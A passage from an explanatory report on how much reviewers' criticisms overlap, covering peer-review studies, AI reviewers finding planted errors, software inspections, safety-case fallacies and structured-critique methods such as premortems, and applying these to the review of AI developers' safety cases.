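Whether an issue was correct made no detectable difference to whether area chairs kept it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the area chair "filters by consensus, not by truth". Area chairs kept about 5% of the issues that only one reviewer had raised, whether the AI checker had upheld, partly supported or rejected them. They kept between 30% and 41% of the issues that several reviewers had raised in each of these three groups, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

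The finding that area chairs favour repeated issues is firmer than the finding about whether those issues are correct, because the researchers only had to match the note to the reviews, without knowing who was right. Some of the tenfold difference may come from the matching itself, since an issue that three people have worded differently has more chances to match a sentence in the note, but that seems unlikely to explain most of it.

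The comparison of correct and incorrect issues has all the weaknesses of the AI checker, and the revised papers may distort it further. If an area chair tells the authors to add a missing experiment and they do, the request may later look mistaken because the revised paper includes the experiment.

Area chairs can also reasonably defend favouring repeated issues, because they have to summarise many comments in a short note and the number of reviewers who raised an issue may be a fair guide to its importance. But the experts in Kim and colleagues' study rated shared criticisms as highly significant only about six percentage points more often than unshared ones. That difference would not justify keeping repeated issues ten times as often.

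Anyone who summarises safety reviews for a company's leaders has a similar job to the area chairs. If that person chose which issues to keep the way the chairs did, a single specialist's question about the scoring software would have about a one-in-twenty chance of reaching the people who decide on a release.

### Whether reviewers are still independent

The NeurIPS reviews date from 2021, before ChatGPT. Since then, many reviewers have started using language models, which may make their readings less independent. Gusev looked for signs of this in 299,168 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2020 and 2027, and in reviews from NeurIPS, ICML (a third large machine-learning conference) and five groups of journals.

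A language model listed the problems in each review, and then grouped problems that different reviewers of the same paper had raised. Overlap is again the number of shared problems divided by the number in the shorter list. With G_A and G_B as the sets of problems in reviews A and B:

overlap(A, B) = |G_A ∩ G_B| / min(|G_A|, |G_B|)

If one review lists eight problems, another lists five, and they share two, the overlap is 2/5, or 40%. An overlap of 100% means that the longer review contains every problem in the shorter one, though it may also list others.

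Overlap at ICLR stayed between 8.9% and 10.8% from 2020 to 2025, then rose for the 2026 and 2027 conferences. Those last two years are the safest to compare with each other, because Gusev collected both sets of reviews shortly after their release, while the papers were still being discussed. The earlier figures come from final reviews.

| ICLR reviews | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between two reviews of a paper | 12.0% | 21.3% |
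| Problems per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Distinct problems in three reviews of a paper | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems that a third review adds to two others | 6.12 | 5.46 |

Reviewers wrote as many criticisms as before but repeated one another more. The loss of variety is modest, since a third reviewer still adds more than five new problems. Generic complaints do not explain the increased repetition, because overlap still rose from 11.1% to 20.6% when Gusev counted only criticisms that named something specific in the paper, such as a table or dataset.

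To find out whether AI use was involved, Gusev ran every review through MELD, a program that detects text written or edited by a language model. Only one in a thousand reviews from before 2023 scored above MELD's threshold for flagging a review. MELD flagged 44.6% of ICLR reviews in 2026 and 62.7% in 2027.

Papers that attract AI-written reviews might differ from other papers, so Gusev compared reviews of the same paper. For 2026 and 2027, this comparison gave the 4.5 percentage point gap between flagged and unflagged pairs mentioned earlier. The gap was 3.0 points in 2024 and 2025, and similar gaps appeared at NeurIPS and ICML.

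Writing style could account for some of this gap, because language models have a recognisable style and the program that matches criticisms might match them more readily when they sound alike. To test this, Gusev took human reviews of 600 papers from before 2023 and had a language model rewrite two reviews of each paper while keeping their points. Polishing the language raised overlap by 0.5 points and rewriting the reviews from an outline raised it by 0.9, so style can explain only a small part of the gap.

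The detector might also pick out people who always wrote conventional reviews, with or without AI. To test this, Gusev took the ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2023 and treated the 45% with the highest detector scores as if MELD had flagged them. These reviews did not overlap noticeably more than the rest, and in 2020 they overlapped 3.3 points less. A second detector, GigaCheck, also gave gaps of 2.2 points for 2024 and 2025 and 5.4 points for 2026 and 2027.

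These controls make it likely that reviewers who use AI repeat one another more, but they don't prove that AI is the cause. Reviewers who let a model write their reviews may also be busier or less expert, and comparing reviews of the same paper cannot remove differences between reviewers.

Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, and a rise of that size in every pair would account for 3.7 of the 9.3 points. Gusev speculates that some of those 3.7 points could reflect undetectable AI use, such as when a reviewer asks a model for criticisms and then writes them up in their own words.

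Language models did all the matching between reviews, and nobody checked that step by hand. Repeating the whole analysis with three other models on a smaller sample also showed a rise of 7.9 to 9.6 points from 2026 to 2027. The direction of the change therefore does not depend on one model, though all the models could share the same error.

Review forms can also create agreement. In 2023, ICLR gave reviewers a separate box for comments on clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. When Gusev deleted that box from the reviews and repeated the analysis, overlap fell by 1.1 points. Deleting a different box from the 2024 reviews lowered it by only 0.2. The 2027 form replaced "weaknesses" with "critical weaknesses", which may have steered reviewers towards the same major problems and added to the rise. The new wording cannot explain the gap between flagged and unflagged reviews of the same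 paper, because all those reviewers filled in the same form.

Gusev did not check whether the shared criticisms were correct. Overlap would also rise if AI tools helped more reviewers notice a paper's real faults. That would help authors, even though the repeated criticisms would not be independent.

### What AI reviewers repeat

Kim and colleagues also measured how often AI models agree with one another as reviewers. They had Gemini 3.0 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each review the *Nature*-family papers, with access to the text, figures, supplementary files and any computer code. When they compared criticisms from two different models, 20.9% of the pairs matched, about six times the rate for two human reviewers. As with the coding agents that Ron and colleagues tested, using models from different companies did not produce independent work.

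Part of that difference probably comes from the instructions. The researchers told every model to report at most the five most significant problems, while the human reviewers could write as much as they liked. Reviewers who name only the worst faults should agree more than reviewers who also mention small ones.

A single AI reviewer added about as much variety to a human panel as another person would. It made 27.1% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, while a second human made 25.8%. Together, the three models criticised 83.0% of the parts of the paper that the human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46.3% of the humans' actual criticisms. Counting shared topics would therefore greatly exaggerate how much AI and human reviewers agree.

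Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared the complaints in AI and human reviews. They had newer models from the same three companies review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, then sorted the complaints into 14 themes. Complaints that a paper did not compare its method with enough existing ones were more common in the AI reviews, while questions about how much computing the method required were more common in the human reviews.

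The sorting shows only broad topics, and AI may have written or helped write some of the reviews counted as human. They came from the conference where Gusev's detector flagged 44.6% of reviews. If people had written all of them unaided, the difference might have been larger.

AI reviewers also repeat certain mistakes. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study left 260 comments on specific weaknesses in the AI reviews, and the researchers sorted these comments into 16 types. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. An expert replied that the CERN laboratory keeps that material internally and does not expect authors to release it. Another 46 comments described demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

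In 37 comments, experts pointed out that an AI reviewer had said something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the paper described a correction procedure, including an equation. Human reviewers seem to make this mistake too, judging by the NeurIPS criticisms that the papers contradicted.

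A developer could answer the complaint about the air pollution study by pointing to the equation. The complaint about the physics paper is harder to dismiss, because a field's normal practice can be inadequate. If AI reviewers keep asking safety researchers for evidence that the field doesn't usually provide, we can't tell from the number of requests whether the reviewers misunderstand the field or have noticed a gap that its members no longer see.

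The same experts praised AI reviewers for work that people tend to skip, such as checking statistics and reading code. In a paper on using neural networks to model electrons, GPT-5.2 noticed that an equation in the text did not match the algorithm the authors provided. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The expert who assessed that criticism admitted to seldom reading code because it takes too long. If most human reviewers do the same, they will tend to miss the same faults in code, and one AI reviewer can help to catch them, even when three AI reviewers would largely repeat one another.

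### Applying this to safety documents

Reviews of safety documents differ from peer review in ways that affect how much a repeated question means, including the number of reviewers. If two people reviewed a safety case and overlapped as much as NeurIPS reviewers do, they would together raise nine or ten of 27 issues and share only about one, so the developer could expect few repeated questions.

The overlap could be higher or lower than at NeurIPS. Conference reviewers often have several papers to read in a few weeks, while an evaluator working inside a company may spend that long on one developer's tests. With more time, each reviewer should find more of the issues, and two reviewers should agree more often. Unequal access to the test logs would lower the overlap, because outsiders and on-site evaluators would ask different questions.

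Conference papers compete for places, so reviewers discuss whether the work is new and important enough. The NeurIPS committees repeated those general judgements most. Safety reviewers aren't choosing among competing submissions and have little reason to care whether an argument is original, so their comments might overlap less. But a safety case leads to one main conclusion, and reviewers who all test that conclusion may converge on the same few weak steps.

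The most useful difference is in how the developer can answer. Authors can reply to reviewers too, but a developer may be able to search its records or run another test during the review. It can also avoid the problem that made the NeurIPS results so hard to interpret if it keeps the version the reviewers read and dates everything it adds afterwards. If five reviewers say that a test of evaluation awareness is missing, the dates will show whether the developer had already run one and left it out, or ran it only because they asked.

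The developer has an interest in finding that its critics are wrong, so someone else needs to judge its reply. That person should also know what was on the form the reviewers filled in and whether they used the same AI tools. If the form had a box for evaluation awareness, five questions about it are less surprising than they would be unprompted.

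## Experiments with planted or known faults

In the studies of peer review, researchers had to decide afterwards which criticisms were right. An experimenter can avoid that problem by planting faults in a document before anyone reviews it, and then knows which of them each reviewer missed, including any that nobody noticed. But planted faults may be easier or harder to see than the ones authors make themselves.

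### Errors planted in medical papers

In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn took a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. The researchers were testing whether reviewers would do better if they did not know who the authors were or had to sign their reports, but neither made a noticeable difference.

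In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues published *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, which used an invented paper containing ten major and thirteen minor errors. The *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent this paper to its reviewers. Of the 203 who returned a review, 68% did not notice that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions, a flaw that would be an undercutting defeater in a safety case.

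The largest of these trials, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a training workshop, a home-study package, or no training. The reviewers then assessed up to three papers, each with nine planted major errors and five minor ones. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later commentary on peer review, each paper had 418 to 522 reviewers, who each found on average 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors.

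A reviewer therefore had roughly a 0.3 chance of finding a given major error, as in the earlier panel calculation. Some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often noticed the biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. Schroter and colleagues warned editors not to rely on reviewers to find most major errors, especially errors about a study's context.

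Training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. A developer probably can't make up for a weak review panel with a short course.

These trials count what reviewers wrote down, which may be less than they noticed. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw in the first few pages has little reason to list the rest. The same could happen in a safety review, so a developer who fixes the one fault everyone mentioned should ask the reviewers to read the document again.

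### Separate teams, one document

Software engineers have run similar experiments on requirements documents, which set out what a planned program must do. In 1990 Johnny Martin and Wei-Tek Tsai proposed *N-Fold inspection*, in which N separate teams inspect the same document and a moderator merges their lists of faults. They had ten teams of four software engineers inspect the requirements for a railway control system. Each team found only a small part of the combined total, and the lists overlapped little. But the faults had not been planted, so nobody could be sure how many the ten teams had missed.

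In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992), nine teams of three students inspected a 22-page railway document containing 99 planted faults. Each team found 35% of the faults on average, and all nine together found 78%, leaving about 22 that nobody reported.

If the teams had missed faults independently, together they would have found 98% of them and missed about two. *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025) gives this calculation and attributes the shortfall to the students' nearly identical training. That may be part of the explanation, but the shortfall could also be due to some faults being harder to see than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

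In *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi used shorter documents, including two pages of requirements for a costume shop's computer system, with 18 planted faults. The faults were missing information, missing functions, and contradictory or ambiguous statements. In one trial with seven teams of final-year students, no fault was found by every team. Fewer than half the teams found most of the faults, and three were missed by every team.

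Teams with 40 minutes did about as well as teams with 20. Experience mattered more. Eight teams of first-year students together found 62% of the costume-shop faults, while seven teams of final-year students found 83%.

Kantorowitz and colleagues described these results with a simple model. Any one team has a 0.9 chance of detecting the easiest fault, and the chance falls linearly to zero as the faults get harder. It reaches zero after about 80% of the faults for final-year students and about 60% for first-year students. In the model, no team of that kind finds the remaining faults. However, the experiments had at most nine teams, so they could not distinguish a fault that such teams never find from one that they find one time in fifty.

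In the 2025 nuclear-software experiment, the researchers tried to separate gaps in knowledge from lapses of attention. The 23 students inspected requirements documents that contained natural faults. The researchers counted a miss as a lapse only if the student had shown some understanding of the document, the relevant function, and that type of fault. In one set of pairs using a checklist, a student missed 39% of the faults on average, and the researchers attributed 34 of those 39 percentage points to missing knowledge. They inferred the causes from what each student found elsewhere, so the division is rough, but it would help explain why doubling the time made so little difference in the costume-shop trial.

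Pairs of students from different degree courses missed as many faults as pairs from the same course. Pairs using different inspection techniques missed fewer faults, which is consistent with the earlier results for code readers and testers.

### Estimating the faults that remain

A short list of questions can mean that the document is good or that the reviewers were careless. *A Comprehensive Evaluation* (2001) makes this point about software companies that order a second inspection whenever the first finds an unusual number of defects. Such a rule can send a good document back and let a bad one through. Capture-recapture is meant to avoid this problem by using the overlap between the defects that different inspectors find, as well as the number of defects.

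The evaluation compared estimates from several capture-recapture methods with the actual number of defects in inspected documents. Accuracy depended heavily on the number of inspectors. With few inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough, and they could greatly underestimate how many defects remained. The evaluation recommended a method that allows some defects to be easier to find than others.

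Kantorowitz and colleagues' model shows how large the underestimate can be even with many inspectors. Suppose nine teams inspect a document with 100 faults, and detection follows the model for final-year students. The teams can expect to find about 71 faults, with about nine on exactly one team's list and another nine on exactly two. From those counts, the Chao2 formula estimates only about three unseen faults, for a total of 74, when there are 29.

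Twenty of those 29 are faults that no such team would ever find, so the formula leaves them out. It also misses most of the other nine, because some faults in the model are much harder to find than others. A low estimate of remaining issues is therefore weak evidence that a safety review is complete, while a high estimate is a good reason to continue.

### Two readers of real safety arguments

The study closest to this subject used real safety cases. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), suspected that faulty reasoning was common in them. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow:

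- a case for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically in European airspace, known as RVSM;
- a case for storing radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland;
- a preliminary case for managing the whole of Europe's airspace as one system.

Two of the four authors, both with at least a basic knowledge of fallacies from philosophy, read each case separately. For the two airspace cases, they read only the parts set out as diagrams of claims and evidence (nine pages and two pages). The waste case was 22 pages of bulleted text. They highlighted any reasoning they thought was faulty and briefly noted why, naming the fallacies using philosopher T. Edward Damer's standard textbook. They then merged their lists and discussed each comment until they agreed on whether it identified a real fallacy.

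The published tallies list each shared fallacy once in the total, so the number that both readers found follows by subtraction.

| Safety case | Reader A | Reader B | Different fallacies | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer aircraft spacing (RVSM) | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

Reader A had also marked a third passage in the waste case, but the readers later agreed that its reasoning was sound. Across the three cases, both readers found eight of the 45 fallacies, or 18%. They agreed more about overall quality, since both considered the waste case the most convincing.

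The most common fallacy in the RVSM case was using the wrong reasons, meaning evidence that does not bear on the claim. One claim in that case was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid. Four statements were offered in support, but only one was about validity. The other three were reports that various parts of the training had been specified.

Fifteen of the sixteen examples of this fallacy were instances of the same faulty inference. Reader B marked all fifteen, while Reader A marked four and then stopped marking them. If the inference counts as one problem, the RVSM case had 15 different problems, and both readers marked only one of them. They may have agreed on it because it appeared on so many of the nine pages.

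Each reader also marked two ambiguous uses of language in the RVSM case, but not the same two, so comparing only the categories would have wrongly shown perfect agreement.

Both readers found a more substantial problem in each of the two versions of the whole-airspace case. The argument was that if each region was safe, the whole airspace was safe, but it left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft to a colleague in the next region. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing each of several safeguards separately and assuming that they also work together.

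Greenwell and colleagues used two readers to get a fuller list of fallacies, not to measure agreement. The experiment had no planted faults, so it cannot show how many fallacies both readers missed. Capture-recapture would estimate about 20 fallacies in the whole-airspace case, six more than the readers found, but an estimate from only two readers is little more than a guess. The readers had expected to find fallacies, and they alone judged whether they had succeeded. Even so, two careful readers of the same few pages of a safety argument mostly noticed different faults, much as peer reviewers do.

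### Many evaluators, no list of faults

Usability researchers look for features that make a product hard to use. When people who assess the same product report different problems, the researchers call this the evaluator effect. Their studies also lack a known list of faults, so a problem that only one evaluator reports might be a discovery or a mistake. These studies therefore measure agreement rather than accuracy.

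*The Evaluator Effect* (Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen, 2001) reviewed eleven studies of three common evaluation methods. Hertzum and Jacobsen measured agreement between two evaluators by dividing the number of problems both reported by the number at least one reported. The averages ranged from 5% to 65%. For peer reviews, Gusev divided by the length of the shorter list instead, which gives higher figures, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

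Rolf Molich organised a series of comparisons in which professional teams evaluated the same product. *Comparative Usability Evaluation* (2004), by Molich and colleagues, describes one in which nine organisations tested Hotmail, Microsoft's email website. They reported 310 different problems, of which 232 (75%) were each reported by only one organisation. Only two problems were reported by six or more. The organisations chose their own methods and test tasks, which would increase the differences, but even on tasks that most of them used, around 70% of the findings were unique to one organisation.

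Evaluators find different problems even when they study the same evidence. In a 1998 experiment by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, four evaluators studied the same video recordings of four people using a program. Together they listed 93 problems. All four evaluators found 20% of these, while 46% were each found by only one. Giving every safety reviewer the same test logs would therefore remove one source of disagreement, but the reviewers would still ask different questions.

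### AI reviewers and planted errors

AI reviewers are cheap enough that researchers can run many of them on the same planted errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert errors into scientific papers from eight fields. A second model removed those that were trivial or not real errors. A reviewing system got credit only if it quoted the altered passage and explained what was wrong with it.

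The best system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to read each paper passage by passage, found 71.6% of the errors. It caught 85% of the flaws in experiments and 83% of the false claims, but only 70% of the faulty reasoning and 47% of small changes to the mathematics. When the researchers ran the same system with six different models and pooled the results, they found 83.3% of the errors.

Litvak (2026, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first batch was too easy, so Litvak made the test harder by deleting important sentences as well as altering others. The best of eleven systems found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but the eleven systems together found 93.

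Both studies emphasise that different models find different errors, and pooling their findings clearly helped. But the table shows that the models, like the students, still missed many more of the same faults than independent reviewers would have. The last column gives the figure expected for independent reviewers, calculated by multiplying the individual miss rates.

| Experiment | Found by one reviewer or team | Found by all together | Expected if misses were independent |
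|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues: nine student teams | 35% on average | 78% | 98% |
| Nguyen and colleagues: six AI models | 33% to 72% | 83% | 99% |
| Litvak: eleven AI systems | 30% to 71% | 93% | over 99.9% |

Some of the faults that every AI model missed may not have been real faults. Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 to be genuine, two not to be errors, and five to be unclear. A good reviewer might have been right to ignore some of the other seven. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors. A language model did the scoring in both studies.

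AI reviewers can overlook real omissions as well as report false ones. All seven of the errors that no system found in Litvak's experiment were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure they took. Without these, readers cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. No system asked about the missing statements, perhaps because many real papers also lack them.

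This matters for safety cases because several of the most important questions are about tests the developer did not run or results it did not report. If a developer never mentions what happened when testers gave the model better tools, a reviewer has no faulty sentence to object to. Litvak did not test human reviewers, who may overlook such omissions too.

AI reviewers also differ greatly from one another. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark with 357 planted errors in recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, found that three leading models with identical instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they detected. Instructions also affect the results. *FLAWS* (2025) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, found more flaws in 13 short papers when asked to look for errors than when asked to review them. If an AI reviewer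 asks no questions about a safety case, the developer needs to know which model it was and what it was told to do before treating the lack of questions as evidence that the case is sound.

The experiments used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer models may find more errors. Neither main study measured how often the systems objected to correct material. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on ten papers to find its 71 planted errors, and nobody checked the other comments. Experiments with planted errors can therefore show what AI reviewers miss, but not how far to trust a question that several of them raise.

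### Whether the often-found faults were the serious ones

Reviewers seem to notice serious faults somewhat more often than minor ones. In the trial by Baxt and colleagues, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors and 25% of the minor ones. Those who recommended revision found 30% and 22%, and those who recommended acceptance found 17% and 12%. The flaw that *BMJ* reviewers noticed most often, biased assignment of patients, was also serious, because it can invalidate a trial's results.

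That tendency is too weak to make the number of reviewers a good measure of importance. Two-thirds of Baxt's reviewers missed the unsupported conclusions, a very serious fault. The four evaluators who watched the same recordings each chose the ten problems they thought most severe from the combined list of 93. Eleven problems appeared on more than one evaluator's list, but four of those had originally been found by only one or two people. No problem was on all four lists, so the evaluators disagreed about severity as well. Some of the problems that only one organisation found in Hotmail were also serious.

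Many of the faults that inspectors report have little effect on whether a program works. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes an industrial study of more than 100 inspections in which 60% of the recorded issues did not affect how the software behaved. It also describes an experiment by Knight and Myers in which students inspected a program with 45 planted faults. The students found 30 of them and raised 115 issues in total, of which only about 26 appeared to affect how the program ran. These figures cover all reported issues, not only those raised by more than one inspector, but the repeated issues are a subset of them.

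Whether reviewers notice a fault seems to depend more on how visible it is than on how serious it is. The two readers of the RVSM case agreed on an inference that it used fifteen times, while the AI systems all failed to notice that sentences had been deleted. A developer should therefore work out what would follow if each suspected gap were real, including those only one reviewer mentioned, before prioritizing them by number of reviewers.

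## Experiments on structured critique

In the trials with planted faults, most reviewers decided for themselves how to look for the faults. Several professions instead give critics a set procedure, such as assuming that a plan has already failed. If a procedure makes people raise doubts that would not otherwise occur to them, it could uncover some of a panel's shared blind spots. Few experiments have tested this directly, and most instead measure how many points people raise, how confident they feel or how highly judges rate their decisions.

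### Arguing against a claim on purpose

In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup has the job of attacking a proposal, and the others then revise it. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also build a rival proposal on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate until they agree which assumptions to keep.

For the break-in case, a devil's advocate would write the strongest argument that failing 40 exercises does not show that the model is unable to break into a real network. Critics using dialectical inquiry would assume that it can and explain how it could still have failed every exercise. This is close to writing a counter-case, a structured argument that a system has not been shown to be safe.

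In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with ordinary consensus-seeking in groups of business students. Both methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily. In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) reported that groups using either method did better than their average member, while consensus groups did not.

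Later research supports devil's advocacy, but is less clear on whether it works better than dialectical inquiry. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Charles Schwenk, who found that people made better judgements when exposed to a devil's advocate. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups that reversed part of the 1986 result. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, although the groups took longer to finish their plans.

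The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that an assigned critic can replace a sincere one, and describes two relevant experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, four people sat at a table divided by partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Every participant favoured a low sum. The experimenters controlled all the messages, which in some groups included a dissenter's arguments for a high sum. Some participants believed the dissenter was sincere, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to make those arguments.

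Participants who faced sincere dissent considered both sides of the case. Those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view, even though both groups had read the same arguments.

In the other experiment, groups discussed a management problem and then suggested solutions. Only sincere dissent led participants to offer more solutions. An assigned advocate did not have this effect even when everybody knew that the advocate believed the assigned position.

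These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a devil's advocate can be better than no critic but worse than a sincere dissenter. Nemeth measured how the audience responded to a fixed script. The experiments therefore suggest that a developer may take an assigned critic's questions less seriously than the same questions from someone who really doubts the claim, but they cannot show whether an assigned critic would find gaps in a safety case that other reviewers miss.

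*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that people outside the company challenge its safety cases with the explicit aim of finding flaws. A developer could recruit people who already doubt the claim and let them choose which part to attack.

### Imagining that the claim has failed

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, sets out a procedure for finding weaknesses in a plan before anyone carries it out:

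1. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly.
2. Each person spends a few minutes writing down every reason for the failure they can think of.
3. Each person in turn reads out one reason that nobody has yet given, until the team has recorded them all.
4. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

For the break-in case, the leader might say, "A year after release, the model has broken into a customer's network without human help. How did it happen, and why didn't our exercises reveal the risk?" A reviewer who had planned only to check the 40 results would have to think about what those results didn't cover.

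Klein's article supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which it says showed that people became 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experiment found only that people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined an event as certain. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health study, repeats the mistake by describing the result as an improvement in accuracy.

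Gallop provides better evidence in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which compared premortems with ordinary brainstorming. According to Collins, the participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew of serious risks that the original team had missed. Expert judges scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used.

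The premortem teams identified more risks that the judges considered both creative and plausible, and they were more likely to identify the risks that the original team had missed. Of the premortem experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing that a procedure can uncover a shared blind spot. But the 101 participants formed at most 25 teams, and all the teams worked on the same plan.

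Other studies have measured confidence instead. Collins describes an experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a university's plan for an influenza lockdown. A premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar drop among 53 students who assessed a response to a computer security breach. Lower confidence is useful only if people were too confident, and neither study established how good its plan was.

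In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between students who did a premortem alone and those who did one in a group. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result gives no reason to bring safety reviewers together before they write their lists.

People may also imagine failures for which they are not to blame. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies, with 2,345 participants, on tasks such as predicting basketball results and meeting a health goal. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but participants more often blamed their imagined failures on bad luck and other things they could not control, and they were no more likely to try to improve their results. Similarly, a developer's staff might imagine that a customer gave the model a stolen password, and not that the staff had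 tested the model with poor tools. Outside reviewers have less reason to protect the developer, so their lists of imagined failures are a useful check on the staff's.

The third step of Klein's procedure is good for finding rare doubts, because the team records a reason even if only one person thought of it. But the record doesn't show how many reviewers shared a doubt, because nobody reads out a reason that someone else has already given. A developer who wants that number needs to keep the written lists.

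### Giving each reviewer a different role

In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the role of someone who will use the document and does some of that person's work. For a software requirements document, one reviewer might draft tests, another sketch a design, and a third describe how a customer would use the program. A reviewer who has to write a test will soon notice if the document doesn't specify the correct result.

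For the break-in case, one reviewer could plan an attack as a criminal would and check which steps the exercises covered. Another could recalculate the 40 results from the test logs. A third could play a customer's security manager and list what the customer needs to know before giving the model access to a network.

Victor Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading in 1996 with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. They combined individual readers' defect lists to simulate teams with one reader in each role. These teams found significantly more defects than teams whose members read in their usual way. In 2001 Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich compared perspective-based reading with checklists among 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom, and the teams using perspectives again found more defects.

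Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000) tested whether readers in different roles notice different defects. They assigned ten graduate students to each of three roles and found no significant difference in which defects the three groups detected. The benefit of a role may therefore come from having to do something with the document rather than from the variety of viewpoints. If so, three reviewers who all had to rebuild the results from the test logs might do as well as three with different roles. Earlier experiments found a benefit from combining different techniques, but not from combining students of different subjects.

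A reviewer's role, like a box on a review form, can prompt a question, so a question that two reviewers both ask is stronger evidence of a gap if neither one's role called for it.

### Going through a system step by step

Hospitals and engineering firms use more detailed procedures to find hazards. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, tried two of them on a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. With the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), facilitators ask what would happen if each step went wrong. With Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (HFMEA), participants list the ways each step could fail, then rate how likely and how serious each failure would be.

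Each method had its own group of three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. Both groups used the same diagram of the service but produced very different lists.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Also identified by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly identified by the other group | 11 | 14 |
| Not identified by the other group | 33 | 42 |

The HFMEA group gave its highest risk rating to twelve of the failures that it thought needed further analysis. The SWIFT group partly identified five of these twelve and fully identified none. The total number of risks, estimated by capture-recapture, was about 190, and the two groups together had found roughly 110 of them.

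The methods alone may not explain these differences, because different people used each one and HFMEA took six hours while SWIFT took two. But the procedures are supposed to make results depend less on who takes part, and here they did not do so reliably.

Both groups also missed some of the same problems. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a major source of risk, yet it was largely absent from both lists. The diagram covered only work that the service controlled directly, so neither group had a step at which to discuss this communication. Neither group mentioned hygiene or safe needle handling. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the subject because it did not fit the procedure, and then left it out of the results.

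A developer could use the same kind of procedure to review the break-in exercises, asking what would happen if the model lacked the right tools or the scoring software crashed. But if the diagram begins when the testers start the first exercise, no step will prompt anyone to ask how the developer chose the exercises, so every reviewer would have the same blind spot. Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that seem out of scope and returning to them regularly, in case the scope needs to change.

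### Anonymous rounds and AI panels

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert opinion without a meeting. Experts answer questions separately, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers. The experts can then revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for them to disagree with a senior colleague or change their minds.

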